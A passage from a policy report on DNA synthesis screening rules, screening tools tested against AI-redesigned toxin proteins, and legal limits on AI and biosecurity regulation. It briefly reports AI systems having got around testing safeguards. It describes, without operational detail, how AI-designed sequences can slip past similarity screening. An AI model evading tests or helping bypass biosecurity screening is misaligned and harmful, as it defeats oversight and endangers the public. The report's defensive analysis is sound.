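2. Sequence check. Software compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and with a large public collection of DNA sequences. It also works out which protein the DNA would produce and compares that with known proteins.
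3. Human review. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert accepts the order, asks the customer for more information or rejects it.
4. Refusal or report. If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and can report it. American guidance tells suppliers to contact the nearest FBI field office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

Consortium members keep screening records for eight years, so investigators can go back to an order that looked harmless at the time.

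The software usually checks a sequence by finding its "best match", the known sequence that most resembles it, and flags the order if that match comes from a dangerous organism. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that this flags some harmless DNA, because not every gene in a dangerous organism does harm. In September 2024 the US government narrowed its own definition of what to flag to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, which should reduce false alarms.

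False alarms matter because human review is expensive. Reviewers' salaries have not fallen with the price of making DNA, so screening adds proportionally more to the cost of an order than it used to. If screening costs an average of $5, for example, it adds 5% to a $100 order and 25% to a $20 order. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a chosen list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics said it would catch less, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it. Both then helped to found the consortium, whose protocol kept human review.

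### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Companies began to screen before any government asked them to. They had a warning in 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance in 2010, but it was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers followed it. The institute suggested bringing in the rest by limiting where federally funded scientists could buy DNA, because they bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that such a rule would put pressure on every supplier.

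The government took nine years to adopt this idea. In its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the White House science office (OSTP) told agencies to require that the researchers they fund buy only from suppliers that screen. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the single letters of DNA or RNA) from 26 April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more from 13 October 2026.

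Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is three sentences long. The executive order behind the framework had asked NIST, the federal standards agency, for technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for stress tests. Neither agency had produced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

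On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. In the meantime, universities and suppliers knew that the old rules were ending but not what would follow them.

### The national policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, still ties its requirements to federal funding but relies much less on suppliers' own assurances. NIST will set standards for "screeners", which check the sequences, and test whether screeners meet those standards. HHS, working with the Agriculture Department, will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding covered by the policy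 must then buy from suppliers on that list.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy (NSTM-6) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of screening | The supplier's own declaration | A screener that NIST has verified, and a place on the HHS list |
| Shortest sequence covered | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
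| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Sellers check the buyer | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and carry out mock attacks on screeners and suppliers to see what they miss, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science* magazine's coverage.

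The rule on benchtop synthesizers is probably the most ambitious part of the new policy. These machines make DNA in the user's own laboratory, so after the sale no supplier sees what the customer is making. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machine, whereas the new policy covers each synthesis job, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grant funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a strong reason to control purchases. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects this to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

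The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it reaches full force in October 2027.

### Buyers, suppliers and machines outside the policy

The policy's most important omission, common to American biosafety rules, is that it does not bind buyers without federal funding. A hobbyist or a startup funded only by investors can buy DNA from any supplier. The policy "encourages" screening of all orders, but NTI finds that it has no mechanism to bring this about. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, but the science office could hardly do so without a new statute.

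Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, because running two separate systems would be awkward. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to join. Esvelt hopes the policy will nonetheless push companies to screen all their customers. That seems likely for large firms with many university clients, but much less likely for small ones.

Machines already in laboratories are a second gap. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the policy applies only to newly made synthesizers. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to. Unless the manufacturer offers a generous price, a laboratory has no obvious reason to give up a working machine for one that blocks some jobs.

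NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and it may also lack the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the funding is certain. Any delay at NIST would also hold up suppliers, who cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. Late technical standards helped to postpone the EU's rules for high-risk AI, and they could delay the American policy too.

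NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years, but a later administration can rewrite it at any time, as easily as this one replaced the 2024 framework.

### Why careful firms want a law

Screening costs money, delays some deliveries and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it can charge less and ship sooner. An honest scientist gains nothing directly from screening, because the danger comes from other customers, and may reasonably choose the cheaper supplier. The company that screens then loses business, even though its checks protect the public. NSTM-6 acknowledges this problem in its preamble, but its funding condition reduces the problem only among suppliers that want federally funded customers.

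A law binding every supplier would remove most of the advantage of skipping checks, which helps explain why the industry is asking for one. The DNA companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorse a Senate bill to require screening, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office. In June 2026, leaders of DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for legislation, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

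The companies' self-interest is a reason to read the details closely, though it doesn't make them wrong. Large firms can spread the cost of compliance over many orders, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench these firms. Free screening software exists, including tools from the SecureDNA project, which began at MIT, and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. These tools help small suppliers check sequences, but someone still has to review the matches and question the customers.

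### Two bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Senate, 2026) in January 2026. The bill would direct the secretary of commerce to issue binding regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. Suppliers would have to screen their orders and customers, whether the research was publicly or privately funded. The bill would also give the White House 90 days for a wider review of biosecurity oversight, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026).

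The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties and concerns the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

NTI sees strengths in each proposal and wants Congress to merge them. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have one year to write the rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

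The current bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Even if that law passed in spring 2027 and Commerce met a one-year deadline, binding rules would not exist before spring 2028, and American agencies often miss such deadlines. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own screening bills, which could become law sooner but might leave suppliers with several sets of rules.

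### Tests against AI-designed sequences

Screening software recognises dangerous sequences mainly by their resemblance to known ones. AI tools can now design proteins that differ from anything in nature, so researchers have tested whether the software still works on them.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins and viral proteins. They estimated by computer which designs would keep the original's shape, and perhaps its function, and then ran the sequences through screening software. The software could miss some of the redesigned proteins, but it missed fewer after its developers updated it.

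A later laboratory study examined the same question using harmless proteins. It suggested that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to design a protein that gets past updated screening software and still works. This is reassuring, but the study covered only the tools available at the time.

Many of the same researchers then examined shorter pieces of DNA. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) took 5,505 sequences encoding proteins of concern, most of them AI redesigns. They used a computer to divide these into about 700,000 fragments of eight lengths, from 25 to 200 nucleotides. For comparison, they included about 170,000 fragments from 1,036 harmless sequences. They ran every fragment through four screening tools and counted a sequence as caught if a tool flagged at least one of its fragments.

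The researchers scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool judged correctly. FP is the number of harmless sequences it flagged as dangerous, and FN is the number of dangerous ones it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. A tool that examines 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences scores 0.8 if it gets 90 of each right, and 0.5 if it gets 75 of each right.

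Without further changes, two of the four tools did about as well on fragments of roughly 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. The third missed more dangerous sequences as the fragments got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth tools did better. At 50 nucleotides, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

These results suggest that the 50-nucleotide minimum in NSTM-6 is technically realistic, at least with the better tools. They also support having NIST test the tools, since a supplier could not easily tell a good one from a mediocre one by reading the developers' claims.

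The test somewhat favoured the software. Apart from the natural originals, it included only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged at full length in the earlier study, because the researchers wanted to know whether the tools could also detect fragments of them. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell DNA or make screening tools, although they reported both weak and strong results.

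All four tools became less reliable as fragments looked less like known sequences. The researchers believe that current AI design tools mostly cannot design proteins different enough to evade screening based on similarity, but they expect such screening to become less effective as AI design tools improve. Its successor will probably be software that predicts what a sequence does rather than what it resembles, but no version is ready for everyday use. Google DeepMind has shown that it can add a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. Suppliers could use such a mark to identify where a design came from, but only if the developer of the design tool had chosen to add one.

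### Britain, the EU and New Zealand

The EU's proposal would go further than either the British guidance or NSTM-6, because it would apply to the whole market and carry large fines.

| | Who screens | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NSTM-6 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists | In stages until October 2027 | Loss of federal funding |
| United Kingdom, screening guidance | All suppliers, voluntarily | Published October 2024 | None |
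| European Union, proposed Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | National audits, and penalties of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including those with private customers | Stalled | Regulators would work out the procedures |

The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023. It recommends that suppliers verify every customer and have customers update their details every 18 months, and that both suppliers and users keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. It has no equivalent of the American funding condition, so a British supplier that ignores it mainly risks its reputation.

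The EU proposal also covers benchtop synthesizers. Its weakness may be enforcement, which it leaves to the member states. Most of them were slow to name their AI authorities, and auditing DNA suppliers would require specialists, who are also scarce. Another risk is that including screening rules in a wider bill can delay them. New Zealand's rules are part of a gene technology reform bill that, according to Mehta and Hopkins, has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

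American purchasing power could spread screening to countries that don't require it. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of world purchases at around 30–40%, and foreign suppliers that want federally funded American customers will have to meet the American standard. China has no national screening policy, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the international consortium and say they follow its protocol.

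The policy directly covers only some of those purchases. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that about 75% of American life-science research has federal funding. If the same share of those purchases had federal funding, NSTM-6 would cover 22–30% of the world market. The real share may be lower, because drug companies are among the biggest buyers of synthetic DNA.

### How many suppliers screen

Estimates of how much of the DNA synthesis industry screens its orders depend on whether they count DNA or companies. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening, has long put their share at about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. That figure leaves out much of the trade in shorter sequences. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* finds that only a small fraction of the 700 or more known suppliers have screening that an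 outsider can identify. Both estimates can be right if a few large companies make most of the genes and hundreds of small ones share the rest. Some small suppliers may also screen without advertising it.

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. With 700 suppliers, that would mean more than 560 companies. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes DNA screening. Their target counts companies rather than capacity, which makes sense because a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that does not screen.

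They also want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, which may be the harder goal. In an earlier exercise, researchers posing as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. Those members had agreed to a screening protocol, so their failure is a strong argument for the independent tests that NSTM-6 assigns to NIST.

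Monrad and colleagues accept that advances in AI and biology could make screening less dependable than they had hoped, and say they would then change their priorities. They add that their goal depends on securing benchtop synthesizers, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on that full-time.

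## Borders, divided powers and the limits of legal authority

A government with enough staff, a well-drafted rule and good information can still lack the legal power to act. Territory limits whom it can reach, so an official in Brussels cannot search an office in Shenzhen. The division of powers within a state determines whether a national, regional or local body may act. An agency may also do only what the legislature has empowered it to do, and the CDC cited a lack of statutory authority to explain why it had not seized samples at Reedley.

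### Reaching foreign companies through the market

Most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese, so the EU regulates them by setting conditions for doing business in Europe. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act also covers foreign AI whose output people use in the EU. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and deals with the AI Office.

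This works well against a company like Google, which has European subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers. A company with none of these is much harder to punish. The Commission can fine it, but American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines.

European data protection law also applies to foreign companies, and regulators have already had trouble enforcing it against them. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs it found online. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in all, and by late 2025 they had apparently collected none of it. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply because the company had no place of business or customers in the EU. In 2024 the Dutch regulator was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

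Officials can also pressure intermediaries that have European assets. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and around the same time DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. People who already had the app could reportedly still use it. The EU's main power against a firm with no European assets is therefore to make its product harder to obtain.

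A model that its developer never offers in Europe can help someone attack a European hospital. The AI Act gives the Commission little power over that developer, because the Commission's authority depends mainly on access to the European market rather than on where the harm occurs.

### Changing products or withholding them

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread when companies apply them worldwide. Bradford expects this when the EU has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, stricter rules than other places and consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere. Making different versions of the product must also be expensive.

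The condition about different versions fits the testing of frontier models well, because a company trains a model once at enormous cost. If EU law leads it to test the model more thoroughly or guard the weights better, people elsewhere benefit too. The condition fits individual features poorly, since a company can switch them off country by country.

Companies have extended some protections required in one region to customers worldwide and limited others to that region. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers worldwide. OpenAI offered only Europeans a new form for objecting to the use of personal data in training when it restored ChatGPT in Italy in April 2023, after a regulator's order had taken the service offline for about four weeks.

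Other companies delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July. Apple kept its main AI features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025, blaming a competition law. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition law, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. They suggest companies will readily delay a feature but rarely abandon a market of about 450 million people. Most large developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, which also suggests they intend to stay.

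### Parcels at the American border

In biology, the difficulty of regulating across borders often involves small parcels. Under its instructions, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) requires importers to declare biological materials and describe them accurately. Importers must also supply documents such as an import permit or a "letter of no jurisdiction", in which an agency states that it does not regulate the material. Even scientists who are trying to comply may find this confusing, because several agencies often regulate the same research material. CBP officials said they were seeing more and more shipments that broke the rules, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *US border protection warns pharma of risks with incorrect biologic importation*.

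Someone who lies on the form has a fair chance of not being caught. Atanda (2026) writes in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, and that past interceptions were due more to luck than to planning. In July 2024, for example, officers at Detroit airport searched a Chinese researcher's backpack and found small bags of plant material hidden in tissues. According to prosecutors, the researcher first denied knowing about the bags, then admitted that they contained a fungus that damages wheat.

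Shippers can also mislabel material by mistake. Atanda notes that the US Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria for years to laboratories in several states and other countries. The department had believed the bacteria were dead.

Synthetic DNA is even harder to check, because officers would have to sequence a tube's contents to tell part of a dangerous virus from a harmless gene. An American startup without federal funding can order from an overseas supplier that doesn't screen its customers, and American agencies can't inspect that supplier unless the supplier's government consents.

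Overseas suppliers that want American customers may start screening anyway, as Mehta and Hopkins expect, but suppliers that do not need the American market lack that reason to screen. Congress could go further and ban imports of DNA unless an approved screener had checked it. Border officers could feasibly check a certificate instead of the DNA, though a smuggler could still mislabel the tube.

### Who may regulate AI in the United States

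In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and agencies sometimes can by issuing rules under a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone.

States can generally regulate products that come from elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly apply to AI developers based elsewhere. These two laws and a comparable one in Illinois are the main binding American rules on frontier models. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways of overriding state AI laws.

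| Date | Federal step | Intended effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Block most state laws specific to AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Have the Justice Department sue states, and withhold some broadband money from those with "onerous" laws | In force, but cannot preempt a law by itself |
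| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years | Its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal in November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not passed, and one sponsor wants stricter state laws to survive |

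The administration argues that companies need a single standard. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal rule in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Complying with many laws is expensive, especially for startups, and federal agencies have access to secret intelligence that states lack. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so they are weak examples of laws that burden startups.

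Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists no court ruling in the administration's favour. Democratic Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the December order (Murphy's office, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

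Federal pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The state had already postponed the 2024 law while legislators argued about it, so they might have weakened it anyway.

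### What Congress would put in place of state laws

The 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws "with essentially nothing," according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The 2026 proposals offer more in exchange. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the June draft would turn the main state laws on frontier models into federal law and authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also sponsored the separate CAISI bill.

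The draft Great American AI Act would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defined development as everything a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That definition would cover most safety work. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

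The sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional announcements. Their FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. It would leave in place general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and protections for children. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes a Republican co-sponsor as saying that coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research and development. The act could therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which the California and New York revenue tests exclude.

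In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal law would remain in force. This would protect the public if the federal law proved weak, but someone would have to decide which law was stricter. A state law might, for example, require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law.

Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

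Preemption makes most sense if the federal regulator can do the work that states would have to stop doing. Authorising $100 million for CAISI does not provide the money, which Congress must appropriate separately. If preemption began immediately and the money came later or never, the country would have a single standard and very few people to enforce it.

### National authorities in the EU

In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems that use them, such as recruitment software. Governments had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, but ten months later only eight had named the ones for AI products.

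Authorities that governments have named may also lack staff. The AI Act requires governments to give their authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, and to report to the Commission on these resources every two years. There seems to be no public count of how many authorities have the staff they need. Because the high-risk duties were postponed, governments have until December 2027 to prepare for most of the authorities' work, but the Act's bans already apply.

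AI agents make the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office harder to manage. If a startup's recruitment agent treats applicants unfairly, the cause may be the startup's product, which a national authority supervises, or the underlying model, which the AI Office supervises. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention. The Commission's Omnibus proposal put the AI Office in charge when the same company makes both the model and the system, but left supervision split when a startup builds on another company's model.

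### Old statutes after Loper Bright

An American agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and statutes are often ambiguous about technology that did not exist when Congress wrote them. From 1984, judges followed a precedent called Chevron and accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about whether herring boats had to pay for observers the government required. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's interpretation.

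Agencies keep some freedom. Congress can expressly leave a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. Judges still give considerable weight to agencies' factual findings, and earlier rulings that relied on Chevron remain valid.

*Loper Bright* limits agencies most when they stretch an old law to cover a new product. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule treating tests that laboratories design for their own use as medical devices, under a statute whose main provisions on devices date from 1976. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas, relying partly on *Loper Bright*, struck down the rule because it considered such tests a professional service rather than a device. Five days earlier, however, the Supreme Court had upheld a rule that applied a 1968 gun law to kits for assembling guns at home, so agencies can still apply old laws to new products if judges find that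 the wording covers them.

This leaves American agencies with some power over AI but probably not enough for a full system of control. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and that ban could cover a company that lied about its safety tests. A court would be much less likely to find that it also lets the FTC license frontier models. *Loper Bright* also restrains agencies that want less regulation, since judges need not accept the FTC's view that federal law preempts state AI laws.

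A government can avoid some of these disputes by attaching conditions to the money it spends, which helps explain why so many American biosafety rules depend on federal funding. The alternative is new legislation. In October 2026 the chief judge of the federal trial court in Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave AI regulation to the courts, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*. Courts can interpret a law and order compensation for victims, but they have no staff to test models before release.

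### Published code and sequences as speech

Even Congress cannot freely restrict what people publish, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence, holding that the code was speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code could be speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program that broke DVD copy protection. It reasoned that the government was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed.

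Courts do not seem to have settled how this applies to model weights. The case for protecting weights is weaker than for source code, because nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn an idea. A researcher could reply that publishing weights is part of communicating a scientific result. A ban on posting weights would therefore face a serious lawsuit, while a rule on selling access to a model would be easier to defend as ordinary business regulation.

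The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies disclose information. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. xAI has challenged California's law on disclosing training data, partly on free-speech grounds. A lower court refused to suspend that law, and the state told the Ninth Circuit that the law served "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI won, companies might also challenge SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks. Requirements to report confidentially to officials would probably be safer from such challenges, because they don't make companies address the public.

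Biologists have published dangerous information with little legal restraint. The full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus has been public since 2005, and American export controls mostly exempt published research. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board could not compel them to do so. It later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government, by contrast, required one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, to obtain an export licence before publishing, which he did under protest.

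American officials have more legal freedom to regulate the sale of physical DNA than the publication of its sequence. Screening restricts sales, so it is less exposed to a free-speech challenge.

### International bodies without inspectors

Governments could overcome some of these limits by agreeing on common rules and letting an international body check compliance. The network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024, is a modest start. Its members, including the British and American institutes, compare test methods and have tested models together. This helps countries that cannot afford a full team, but the network has no power to inspect a company or demand access to its models.

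Belfield proposed turning the network into an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would monitor national rules on frontier training and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries that did not join could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that these chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Like compute thresholds, the plan works only while frontier training needs huge data centres, and it would not recall Chinese or other open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

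On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre revived the idea of international control by publishing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries were calling for mandatory safety tests and independent oversight, and that the initiative had opened a debate about creating an international monitoring body.

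Neither the United States nor China joined. Their companies train nearly all the most capable models, so a monitoring body without the two countries would have few developers to inspect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The US government might accept narrower cooperation, such as sharing incident warnings, which requires no inspectors.

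Companies have been more willing to make voluntary promises. Teige reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) that governments, researchers and several large AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November 2026 to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings of serious incidents. The pledge could speed up warnings between countries, but a company that breaks it mainly faces embarrassment.

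The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with nearly 190 members, has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It requires governments to prohibit such work on their territory, including in private laboratories. But it provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

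Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a country determined to cheat, while exposing companies' trade secrets and defensive research. The first objection has some merit, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers materials with peaceful uses, and its organisation regularly inspects chemical plants. That organisation has around 500 staff, while the biological convention's support office has only a handful.

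President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software might help inspectors notice unusual purchases or research, but they would still need permission to enter a facility. The treaty's members set up a working group on verification in 2022. The group works by consensus, so any government can block an agreement on inspections.

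## Handing checks to standards bodies, codes and private auditors

A government short of experts or time can delegate part of its regulation. It sets the outcome it wants, such as aircraft that very rarely crash, and a standards body, a panel of experts or a private auditor writes the detailed rules or does the checking. Officials then supervise these organizations and experts rather than every company.

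The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees approve much of a design on its behalf. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to take back all of that work.

A state that hands off checks still needs staff who can judge how well they are done, and the legal power to see that work and reject it. Otherwise, officials cannot tell whether a product is safe or its maker has just found a lenient auditor.

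### Technical standards for the AI Act

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. It requires human oversight, for example, and a standard is supposed to explain how a company can provide it. A standard gains legal effect in five steps.

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Its request for the AI Act covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.
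2. Experts from the national standards bodies write a draft in a joint committee called JTC 21.
3. The national bodies and the public comment on the draft in an "enquiry", which a formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the matching standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. A weak standard could be worse than no standard, because an understaffed authority would have to win a case against a company that had followed the official standard.

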